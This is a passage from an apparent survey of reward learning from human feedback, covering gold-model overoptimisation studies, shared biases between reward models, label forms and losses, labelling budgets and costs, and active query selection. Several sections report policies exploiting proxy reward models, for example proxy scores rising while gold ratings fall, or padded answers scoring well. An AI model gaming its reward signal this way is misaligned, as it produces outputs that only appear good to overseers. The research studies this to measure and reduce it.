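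For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth with M. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, too close to the formula's result to distinguish the two. With noiseless labels, tests on the two larger proxies favoured √log M over log M. When Aouad and colleagues sampled the labels instead, 33.6% of them changed, but the formula still explained at least about 95% of the variation.

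They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution. The gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term that depends on M, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, and with a real proxy it risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of labels adds only about 0.7 to that term, so it justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

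Raychev and colleagues used generative reward models, which are language models that read two texts and write a verdict instead of giving each text a score. They trained their gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Some proxies answered immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The proxies then judged new pairs of stories that a policy generated during its training.

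The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but they were usually worse to train on. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained on the immediate-answer proxy reached a higher peak gold rating. The mean advantage was 126 Elo points, or about a 67% win rate. One policy trained on a reasoning proxy showed clear overoptimisation. Between training steps 320 and 460, its proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two kinds of proxy were trained with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be why the reasoning proxies did worse.

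*Efficient Exploration at Scale* used its gold model to compare how efficiently methods use labels. The baseline collected all its labels on responses from the starting policy, trained a reward model and then optimised the policy. The best method updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and requested a label for the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, as estimated by 100 small networks attached to the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the baseline's result with 200,000.

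An advantage for fresh labels is consistent with the earlier curves. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k, provided that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. The DeepMind team's larger figure, a thousandfold saving in labels at a million choices, is an extrapolation that assumes the baseline's curve continues to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the team used.

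### Shared blind spots

All of these results use the gold model's relation to its proxies as a stand-in for people's relation to a reward model. But the gold model and its proxies are all reward models, so they may make the same mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will score higher on both gold and proxy, and the experimenter will record an improvement even though a reader would think the answers had got worse. An experiment with closely related models will therefore tend to understate overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues, whose gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people.

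*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives later, more concrete evidence for this worry. The paper covers reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Two of these models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When they scored every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The difference between the families persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. A proxy built on the same family as the gold model may therefore agree with it on matters that the labels never covered.

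The problem is most serious for Raychev and colleagues, who used Qwen3 for the gold judge, the proxies and the policies. Their gold judge also answers immediately, like the proxies that did better. They suggest that on unfamiliar text a fine-tuned judge may revert towards the preferences of its original model. If so, part of the advantage would exist only because the judges come from the same model. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies in each of two settings. It preferred the immediate-answer side in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) in the first and 25 of 40 (63%) in the second, whereas the gold ratings imply about 69% and 82%. All these figures have wide margins of error, but they give little reason to think that another judge would favour the immediate-answer side as strongly.

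Choosing a gold model from another family, as Aouad and colleagues did, reduces the overlap but can't remove it, because some of the bias comes from the human data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among preferred responses in preference datasets, and that people systematically reward responses that flatter their views. It also lists biases in leading reward models towards agreeing with the user, certain positions in a list of answers and particular styles. Two models from different companies can easily have learned the same biases.

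### Errors in the gold model, and its single opinion

A gold model can also make errors of its own. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in one experiment. In another, it trained a policy to find bad responses that leading reward models score highly, and the policy succeeded against models including the one used as the gold standard. The successful responses included text with no punctuation and text with random words in the middle. The riddle from the original experiment is a milder case. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked one about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

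Such errors do less harm because the policy never trains on the gold score. The policy can exploit a flaw in the gold model only if the proxy has the same flaw or the policy finds it by chance. But the proxy can learn flaws from the labels, and in all of these studies the model that supplied the labels also scored the result. If the simulator in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* overrates responses containing a certain phrase, the method that learns this from the fewest labels will look the most efficient.

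A judge that sees two texts at a time can also miss faults that appear only across many texts. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the immediate-answer proxy began with the same line when the policy's gold rating was highest. Someone who read twenty of these stories would notice the repetition, but the judge based each verdict on a single pair.

The gold model also applies one consistent standard, which no group of labellers does. Sampling the labels makes each one less predictable, but they all still come from a single set of scores, so the noise averages out with enough data. Disagreement between people who like brief answers and people who like thorough ones doesn't average out this way, because it doesn't come from a single set of scores. The DeepMind method looks for pairs whose outcome is hard for its reward model to predict. With real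 labellers, some of those pairs would probably be hard to predict because people's preferences differ, and further labels on them would improve the reward model less than the simulator's labels do.

Gao and colleagues name a related gap as the main limitation of their work. People sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, so a policy can exploit the labellers as well as the proxy. In a gold-model experiment, the labels are correct by definition, so overoptimisation against the labellers can't occur.

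### The case for the gold model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the main argument for the method: a small model imitating a large reward model resembles a large model imitating people, whose judgements are more complex still. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* defends its simulator similarly, noting that it is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models that learn from it. The experiment has to reproduce a model too simple to fully capture the judgements it learns from, and a difference in size does that. But the size of this difference varies widely. The 70-billion-parameter gold model was between 17 and 117 times the size of its proxies, while the gold model in the original experiment was only twice the size of its largest proxy.

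Gold models' preferences are also at least related to human ones, because the original gold model and the Gemini-based simulator were trained on human feedback and the story judge on readers' votes. But the story judge's 79% agreement applies to stories that people wrote, and a policy's stories become less like those as it trains.

The strongest reply is that a study of how proxies fail needs only a fixed standard, a proxy that learned it imperfectly and a policy that exploits the difference, so the gold model needn't have human tastes. This reply works for the general finding that gold reward rises and then falls, and that larger proxies and more labels delay the fall. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in policies trained on human preferences between summaries, not a gold model's labels. The reply is weaker for the values of a and b, which may depend on how closely the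 gold model and the proxies are related. It is weakest when a study uses the gold model to compare two methods, since the winner may simply suit that model.

Researchers ranking methods can guard against this by repeating the comparison with a different labeller. Ackermann and colleagues proposed retraining the reward model during optimisation, giving more weight to old labels on responses that resemble the policy's current ones. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model, their method won 74% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 63% for standard reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results instead, the win rates were 70% and 57%.

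## Label form: returns, comparisons, ratings and ties

The gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment computed a score for every response, but the proxy reward models were trained only on which of two responses scored higher. An oracle's labels usually contain less information than the oracle has, and the experimenter decides how much to include. That decision affects what a reward model can learn and whether a person could have given the same labels.

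### One pair, four labels

Suppose an oracle judges two 50-step segments with true returns of 12 and 9. It can report both returns, or only which is higher. It can rate each segment "good" if its return is at least 10, "neutral" from 5 up to 10 and "bad" below 5. It can also compare the two but declare a tie when the returns differ by less than 4.

| Form | Label | Gap between the returns | Absolute quality |
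|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 12 and 9 | Exactly 3 | Exact |
| Comparison | First preferred | More than 0 | Unknown |
| Ratings | "Good" and "neutral" | More than 0 | First at least 10, second between 5 and 10 |
| Comparison with ties | Tie | Less than 4, in either direction | Unknown |

A comparison records only which segment is better, so two segments with returns of 12 and 10 get the same label as two terrible ones with returns of 2 and 1. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that a person comparing two bad clips can't say that both are bad. Ratings allow that, but they don't record the order within a class. If "good" starts at 10, returns of 12 and 10 get the same rating, while 10.1 and 9.9 get different ones.

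A tie does not show the order, but it limits the size of the gap. The tie rule also makes a stated preference more informative, because the preference then implies a gap of at least 4. Simulated annotators often follow such a rule, and real people declare ties too. Another option is a graded comparison, such as "slightly better" or "much better", which gives both the order and the rough size of the gap.

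### What unlimited labels would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a reward model could learn from unlimited labels of each form. Exact returns for every possible trajectory from the start of a task would determine the reward almost completely. They would leave open only the rewards in situations the agent can never reach and any potential-based shaping (described above) with a potential of zero in the starting states. Neither changes which policy is best in that environment. Real datasets contain only some of the possible trajectories, so a model can still credit the key with the chest's reward, as in the earlier example.

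Comparisons leave more of the reward function undetermined. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the two returns in the example to 17 and 14. This changes the return labels and, with the same cut-offs, changes the second rating to "good", but the first segment is still preferred. If the second segment had 100 steps instead of 50, the same addition would raise its return from 9 to 19 and reverse the preference.

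Comparisons without noise determine only the order of the returns, which may not be enough to choose the best action when actions have random outcomes. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 12, 9 and 0, and an agent can either have the middle one for certain or take an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 6 on average, so the agent should take the certain option. If the returns were 12, 1 and 0, every comparison would come out the same, but the agent should gamble.

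Noise in comparison labels can help show how far apart two segments' returns are. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the first segment about 95% of the time when its return is higher by 3, and 73% of the time when it is higher by 1. The size of the gap can be inferred from these frequencies, but never from a perfect oracle's answers. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies on unlimited data and on exactly this kind of noise. If a person errs for other reasons, their answers may not reveal the gap at all.

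When a perfect oracle supplies the labels, the overall scale of the learned rewards depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large rewards. This is because doubling all the rewards still lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, even if the model already orders every pair correctly. For a pair with a predicted reward gap of 3, the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.002.

Ratings with known cut-offs put limits on each segment's return. If the cut-offs are unknown, as they usually are when a person does the rating, ratings give only the order of segments in different classes.

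### A loss for each form

Early and colleagues, whose oracle reported returns, note that changing the form of the label requires changing the loss. Suppose a reward model predicts returns of 10 and 8 for the two segments in the example.

- **Returns** call for squared error. The loss is (12 − 10)² + (9 − 8)² = 5, and it reaches zero only when both predictions are exact.
- **Comparisons** call for the cross-entropy loss described earlier. The predicted gap is 2, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Predictions of 110 and 108 would have the same loss.
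- **Ratings** call for an ordinal loss, which uses the order of the classes. A common one turns the distance between a prediction and the cut-offs into a probability for each class. A prediction of 10 lies on the border of "good", so that rating has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A prediction of 8 gives "neutral" a probability of 0.83 and a loss of 0.18.

A simpler approach is to number the ratings and apply squared error, but this assumes that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good".

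Ordinal losses also suit graded comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies them to two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people rated on a seven-level scale how much better one response was than the other. Its method learns the cut-offs between levels together with the reward.

The usual treatment of ties can push a model's predictions away from the true reward gap. Christiano and colleagues' loss gives each segment half the preference, so it is lowest when the predicted gap is zero. In the example, the oracle declares a tie although the true gap is 3, and predicting that gap correctly gives a loss 0.86 above the minimum. An ordinal loss with cut-offs at −4 and 4 is also lowest at a predicted gap of zero, but the correct prediction is only 0.28 above its minimum.

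### R4: learning from the order of ratings

White and colleagues' method, RbRL, rescales the predicted returns to between 0 and 1 and divides this range into one band per rating class. It sets the edges so that each band contains as many segments as the person put in that class. The predicted probability of a rating is highest when the return is in the middle of its band. Kharyal and colleagues object that this pulls all the "good" segments towards the same return, even though some may be much better than others.

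Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. Each training step draws one trajectory from every class, predicts the returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. Suppose the classes are 0 for "bad", 1 for "neutral" and 2 for "good":

| Trajectory | Rating | Predicted return | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
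| A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is 2/3. It falls to zero once the model predicts a higher return for A than for C. Ordinary ranks don't work for gradient-based training, because a small change in a return usually doesn't change its rank. R4 therefore uses a sorting method whose approximate ranks change smoothly with the returns.

Kharyal and colleagues proved that, with error-free ratings and a flexible enough reward model, the solutions to this loss are exactly the reward functions that put trajectories from different classes in the right order. The person's true reward function is always among them, whereas RbRL's loss can exclude it. The proof doesn't show which solution training will produce, and some may lead to poor policies.

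Kharyal and colleagues' offline tests used simulated ratings based on return thresholds, as described earlier. Two tasks had four rating classes and the third had six. R4 had the higher mean final return on all three, but the difference was statistically significant only on Reacher, where a robot arm must move its tip to a target. On the other two tasks, R4 learned significantly faster.

The online tests don't isolate the effect of the loss as these do, but they show that two methods can perform very differently with the same form of label. In the Cheetah results above, the two rating methods came first and last. On a running task for a four-legged robot, the rating methods RbRL and R4 scored 467 and 451, while the best comparison method scored 215.

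### Ratings from eight people

Kharyal and colleagues then collected ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper. Participants chose their own number of classes, could add a lower class if they saw a clip worse than any before, and could skip clips. They rated 159 clips of Reacher or 115 of Hopper. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person on 100 of that person's ratings, drawn at random, so participants didn't have to use the same rating scale.

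The human ratings looked unlike the simulated ones. Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging between 6 and 7. As mentioned earlier, they used these classes unevenly, so fewer pairs of clips can be ordered from their ratings. If 100 ratings are spread equally over five classes, 4,000 pairs have different ratings, but if one class holds 80 clips and the others five each, only 1,750 do. R4 also draws from every class at each step, so a clip alone in its class appears in every draw, and a mistaken rating for it would do more damage than most mistakes.

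Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people value things the reward function omits. Inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and telling the two explanations apart would require asking people to rate the same clips again.

R4 nevertheless coped well with these ratings:

| Mean final return | R4 | RbRL |
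|---|---|---|
| Reacher, simulated ratings | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Reacher, human ratings | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper, human ratings | 1,410 | 724 |

Kharyal and colleagues describe the gap between simulated and human ratings as small, and they plot it only for Reacher. The figures in the table come from experiments that selected clips differently, so they show the size of the gap only roughly. Still, R4 with human ratings did better than RbRL with simulated ones, so on this task the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than whether an oracle or a person gave the ratings.

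The instructions may have helped keep the gap small. They ranked staying near the target above reaching it several times, and reaching it once and leaving last. People who had to form their own idea of good behaviour might have disagreed more with the reward function. Most of the eight participants also worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning.

### Judging groups of clips

An interface can also collect several comparisons with one judgement. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that arranges clips by similarity in a circular chart. The user selects two groups and says which is better. For groups of eight and five clips, the program creates eight labelled pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. Creating all 40 possible pairs often led to policies that stopped improving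 too early.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried this groupwise interface and a standard pairwise one on Hopper, labelling for 21 minutes with each. The groupwise interface produced 87% more preferences, and 10.8% of them contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. The resulting policies averaged a true reward of 1,043 with the groupwise interface and 648 with the pairwise one. The groupwise policy was better for seven of the ten participants, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants found the pairwise interface easier to use.

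Simulations suggest that part of groupwise comparison's advantage comes from the number of labels. When Kompatscher and colleagues allowed every method the same number of preferences, groupwise comparison with automatically selected groups did significantly worse than pairwise comparison. A judgement about groups can also be wrong for individual clips. If the clips in one group have returns of 12 and 5 and those in the other have 9 and 6, the first group has the higher average, but the program will mislabel one of the two pairs however it matches the clips.

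A simulated user who chose the groups did better than both, though its lead over pairwise comparison was not significant when the number of preferences was equal. This user chose groups by their true average returns. People can judge only roughly which clips are good, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of letting them choose.

### The same oracle with different labels

*The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Makarov, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, varied the label form while keeping the task and the oracle's reward function fixed. The oracle gave exact returns, noisy scores, comparisons, or comparisons with a preference strength. The noisy scores were returns divided by 100 and rounded down, with an error of up to 3 on a scale of about ten points. These are the mean rewards over five seeds on Pendulum, a balancing task, where higher is better.

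| Labels | Exact returns | Noisy scores | Comparisons | Comparisons with strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −288 | −845 | −1,030 | −507 |
| 25 | −289 | −816 | −369 | −253 |
| 50 | −253 | −350 | −239 | −335 |
| 100 | −212 | −230 | −432 | −268 |
| 200 | −182 | −210 | −309 | −269 |

Ten exact returns worked better than 200 comparisons. When the scores had realistic errors, it took about 100 of them to come close to the exact returns. An experiment with exact returns can therefore make a method seem to need far fewer labels than it would with people. The results for comparisons are erratic, since 50 labels did better than 200, and five seeds are too few to rank label forms whose results are close.

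A larger study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, with 10,000 labels of each kind. Ratings ran from 1 to 10, with each step covering an equal range of returns. Comparisons left out pairs with nearly equal returns. Demonstrations and corrections came from expert policies. For descriptions, a program grouped similar states and actions into clusters, and the oracle reported the average true reward of each cluster. The sixth kind compared two clusters.

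Descriptions and comparisons of clusters generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage over the other forms. When Metz and colleagues added noise, the rewards learned from descriptions lost less of their agreement with the true reward than those learned from ratings or ordinary comparisons.

This ranking partly reflects how much information about the reward the oracle provided in each form of label. A description gives the reward for a particular kind of step, which can't be read from a label for a whole segment. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be difficult to collect from people. Giving each form the same number of labels doesn't make the comparison fair, because 10,000 descriptions contain much more information about the reward than 10,000 comparisons and would be much more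 work for a labeller.

Combining forms had mixed results. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single form on one running task but did no better than the average form on a walking task. *MAVRL* (2026) instead trains one reward model on several forms at once, with a separate probability model for each, and reports better rewards and more robust policies. In theory, a combination helps when each form determines something about the reward that the other doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues found that most forms leave similar things undetermined.

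### Choosing a form and counting its cost

An oracle experiment should use a label form that the intended labellers could provide. Exact returns are useful as an upper limit, because a method that fails with them is unlikely to succeed with less information. They are a poor substitute for human scores, since people find open-ended numbers hard to give. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a study of how crowds rate things, participants took longest per question when they had to choose a number freely. Many found it hard to keep their scale consistent because they had to remember all their earlier answers.

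Comparisons suit segments of equal length and similar quality, which would often get the same coarse rating. Ratings are more useful when the researcher needs to know whether any of the behaviour is good yet. If the outcomes of actions are random, how much better one segment is than another matters, which favours graded comparisons or ratings with several classes. The number of classes also needs testing, because in White and colleagues' simulations more classes improved the results on a walking task but worsened them on a four-legged robot.

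Whether a budget counts labels or segments can change which label form does better. Kharyal and colleagues counted one rating or one comparison as one label, so the comparison methods would have required a person to watch twice as many segments. In Makarov's results, 50 comparisons did better than 50 noisy scores (−239 against −350), but the comparisons involved 100 segments. If both forms are limited to 50 segments, only 25 comparisons are possible, and the noisy scores do slightly better (−350 against −369). Both differences are small relative to the variation between seeds.

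Neither the number of labels nor the number of segments accurately measures a person's time. In a test with 20 people, White and colleagues recorded about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. A comparison therefore took about 1.6 times as long as a rating, so counting labels understates the time it takes and counting segments overstates it. Groupwise judgements complicate the count further, because one answer can produce eight labels. Kompatscher and colleagues avoided the problem in their human study by allowing the same labelling time for both interfaces. An oracle answers instantly, so a simulated study can equalise labelling time only if it uses times per label measured with people.

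## Label sparsity: how many judgements a study can afford

An oracle can label every pair in a dataset at any time, and it doesn't become less accurate as it labels more. A method can therefore use far more labels in a simulation than its intended users could supply. Lee and colleagues, for example, allowed 500 to 2,000 queries on their walking tasks but 10,000 or 20,000 on their robot-arm tasks. At seven seconds per answer, the average in one study described below, a person would need about an hour to answer 500 queries and 39 hours to answer 20,000.

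### Setting a budget and varying it

A realistic budget is the number of labels that the intended users have the time or money for. It should cover every label the work depends on, including those used to warm up the reward model, choose its settings and test it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) sets a budget of 60 queries, or about seven minutes of work. Its reward models also received eight labelled pairs at the start, and scoring them took another 3,000 labels per task. An oracle supplied those test labels without human work, but people would have had to do about 44 times as much labelling for the test as for the training.

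A simulated study should also limit when labels arrive. An oracle can label one query at a time, with the reward model updated after each answer, but *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that collecting labels in batches is more realistic at a large scale. The timing of the batches may matter too. Lee and colleagues found that asking more queries early or late in training gave no big gain over equal batches in most tasks. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which used simulated labels to train language models, found it better to collect more of the labels early.

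Results at a single budget can mislead, so a study should report a curve over several. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, proposed a method that looks for pairs that are easy to tell apart. These are its success rates with simulated labels on two robot-arm tasks, in per cent:

| Queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial: CLARIFY | 59.5 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
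| Turning a dial: baseline | 49.5 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| Sweeping an object: CLARIFY | 54.0 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| Sweeping an object: baseline | 49.7 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 63.3 |

On the sweeping task, CLARIFY's lead is 4 points at 100 queries, 12 at 500 and between 5 and 6 at 2,000. The curve also shows how many labels a method saves. On the dial task, CLARIFY did as well with 100 queries as the baseline did with 2,000. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 76.5% of the time on that task, so CLARIFY had reached the ceiling by 500 queries and larger budgets could show no further progress. (The paper calls the baseline a plain reward model, but its averages at 1,000 queries match those of OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, in the main results, so it is probably OPRL.)

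The best method can depend on the number of labels. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that one way of choosing comparisons worked best with a virtually unlimited budget and another when labels were scarce. The curve of results against number of labels should also start at zero, with a constant reward or an untrained model, because training on a few labels can give worse results than using none.

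### What a label costs

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same sum buys from people and from language models. It put the price of a human preference example at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic helpfulness example at $0.0102. For each synthetic example, one language model writes the conversation and another chooses the better response. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The 100,000 labels in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment would cost $130,000 at the human price.

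The human price is a rough estimate. Banerjee and colleagues divided the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid crowdworkers by the number of examples, which gave $1.30 to $1.55 each. Those crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful responses from language models, which is different work from the labelling in the datasets that Banerjee and colleagues trained on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking a trained annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 for about 5,000 labels, or 0.7 cents each, which is less than the synthetic price. Comparing two short clips takes seconds, while comparing two long answers can take minutes, so a budget should be based on the price of judging the kind of material the study will use.

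The judge accounted for 98.5% of the cost of a synthetic example because it voted 32 times on every pair. With a single vote, an example would have cost about $0.0005.

### Human and synthetic data at the same cost

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on either human or synthetic data. For human data only, they also tested a $13,000 budget, which bought 10,000 examples. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, then trained on the preferences. The language model gpt-oss-20b judged how often the trained model's response was better than a reference response, over 2,048 test prompts.

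At every budget tried with both sources, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, for example, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of three human helpfulness datasets, stayed close to their untrained level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, Llama and Qwen. On summarisation, human data did not match synthetic data for any model. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources did not beat the better single source.

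Qwen's results with human summarisation data show why the curve needs to include the model's score before training. The untrained model won 41% of comparisons. It won 20% after training on 230 examples, 42% after 6,000, and 53% after 12,000. Researchers with 769 examples would have concluded that human data does harm.

These results depend on the assumed price of human labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that varying it from $1.00 to $1.60 changed little. But at Skywork's lowest price, 10,000 examples would cost $1,000, and human data would do better at equal cost for Llama and Qwen on helpfulness. People probably could not label HelpSteer3's examples that cheaply, because they average over 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

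The experiment also compares whole datasets, so it cannot isolate the effect of the labels. A small language model wrote the synthetic conversations, while the human datasets contain different prompts and responses. The preferences in one human dataset are inferred from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made every model worse. To compare the labels alone, people and the judge would have to label the same pairs.

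Scoring by a language model is another weakness. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, gpt-oss-20b agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. These rates are close, but the sample is small. The scoring judge may also have similar biases to the model that labelled the synthetic data, which would favour the synthetic data.

### Choosing which pairs to label

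When labels are scarce, it may help to choose the pairs carefully. This is called active query selection, and most versions select pairs whose outcome the reward model cannot predict. This uncertainty can be measured by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is 50%, or by disagreement among several reward models trained on the same labels. Shin and colleagues measure disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that rate the first segment higher. This value is highest when the models are evenly split.

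Lee and colleagues compared these measures with random selection on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. They also tested coverage-based selection, which picks pairs as different from one another as possible. Both uncertainty measures led to higher returns than random selection, while coverage-based selection did no better than random and took longer to compute. In another test, with 2,000 queries, the simulated teacher marked a pair as tied when its two returns were close. Uncertainty-based selection produced more ties than the other schemes but still led to the highest returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns more from uncertain queries.

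Uncertainty-based selection may work less well with human labels than with oracle labels. The Bradley–Terry probability approaches 50% as the two predicted returns get closer, so once a reward model is roughly right, the pairs it is least sure about often have nearly equal true returns. A perfect oracle always labels these pairs correctly, but a person may be unable to choose or may guess. *SENIOR* (2025) adds that this kind of selection can pick clips in which the robot barely moves, which are hard to compare and provide little information about the task.

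In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how well people handle near-ties. Five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot, then judged which of two other videos was closer to it in body height and tilt, or answered that they couldn't decide. They all judged the same 105 pairs, taking about seven seconds on each. For the closest pairs, about 60% of the answers were "can't decide". Once the gap exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale, everyone could always choose. When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on close pairs, so near-ties in this test led mainly to undecided answers rather than wrong ones. The reference video made the judgement easier than usual.

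Mu and colleagues found more errors. In a test with people on a simulated walking robot, they compared CLARIFY with OPRL, which chose pairs by disagreement:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that people answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 queries, CLARIFY would therefore get about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and OPRL about 36 right and 18 wrong. The test had only three runs per method and didn't include random selection, so it doesn't show that choosing pairs by disagreement is worse than choosing them at random. When Mu and colleagues chose only the easiest pairs, using simulated labels, success on the dial task fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the pairs were too alike.

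The width of the tie rule partly determines how serious the problem looks in a simulation. Lee and colleagues' teacher declared a tie when two segments' returns differed by less than 10% of the policy's average segment return. Mu and colleagues' teacher skipped a pair when the difference was under 50% or 70% of the average in the dataset. With the 50% rule, only 13% to 32% of the pairs that OPRL chose on four tasks were clear enough to label. Researchers can set the width from a small test with people, as Kadokawa and colleagues did.

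Language-model studies disagree about how much active selection helps. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* found that pairs with small predicted gaps worked best, but it used oracle labels and treated every pair as equally costly to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested one active strategy on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found little or no benefit over random selection.

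### From oracle labels to crowd labels

Zhou and Biyik tested active selection first with an oracle and then with labels from a crowd. Their method estimates a reward model's uncertainty without training several copies of the model. They compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 tasks, including simulated robots and mazes. Their oracle sampled its answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made roughly 5% to 15% of the labels wrong. For each method, they chose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000, either at random or actively, and scored the reward model on how well it predicted held-out labels.

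The active versions selected pairs by information gain, which separates two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose four reward models predict the chance that the first segment wins. For pair A, two predict 95% and two predict 5%. For pair B, all four predict 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so its entropy is 1 bit in both cases. But a label for pair A will be evidence against two of the models, while a label for pair B cannot distinguish between them. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for pair A and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for pair B.

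With oracle labels, active selection by information gain was significantly better than random selection for three of the five methods. It gave Zhou and Biyik's own method a small improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and it did not help the fifth method. When active selection used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, it no longer helped the two best methods.

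With crowd labels, active selection was no better than random for any of the five methods, and none of them predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik think this happened because the labellers had different preferences, which a reward model built for one person cannot represent. Near-ties could also have contributed, because active selection may have chosen the pairs people found hardest. The test cannot separate these explanations. If the held-out labels also came from the crowd, errors in those labels would have made any real advantage of active selection harder to detect.

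Saving labels may also have little effect on the final policy. Using oracle labels, Zhou and Biyik found that policies trained on the reward models from all five active methods performed about equally well.

### More pairs or repeated labels

Researchers who expect mistakes can ask several people about the same pair and take the majority answer. Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Three annotators produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

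0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844.

With 300 labels, a study can have either 300 pairs at 75% accuracy or 100 pairs at 84.4%. One way to compare these options is by information. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a label that is right with probability q carries 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

| Use of 300 labels | Pairs | Expected right and wrong | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
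| One label per pair | 300 | 225 and 75 | 57 bits |
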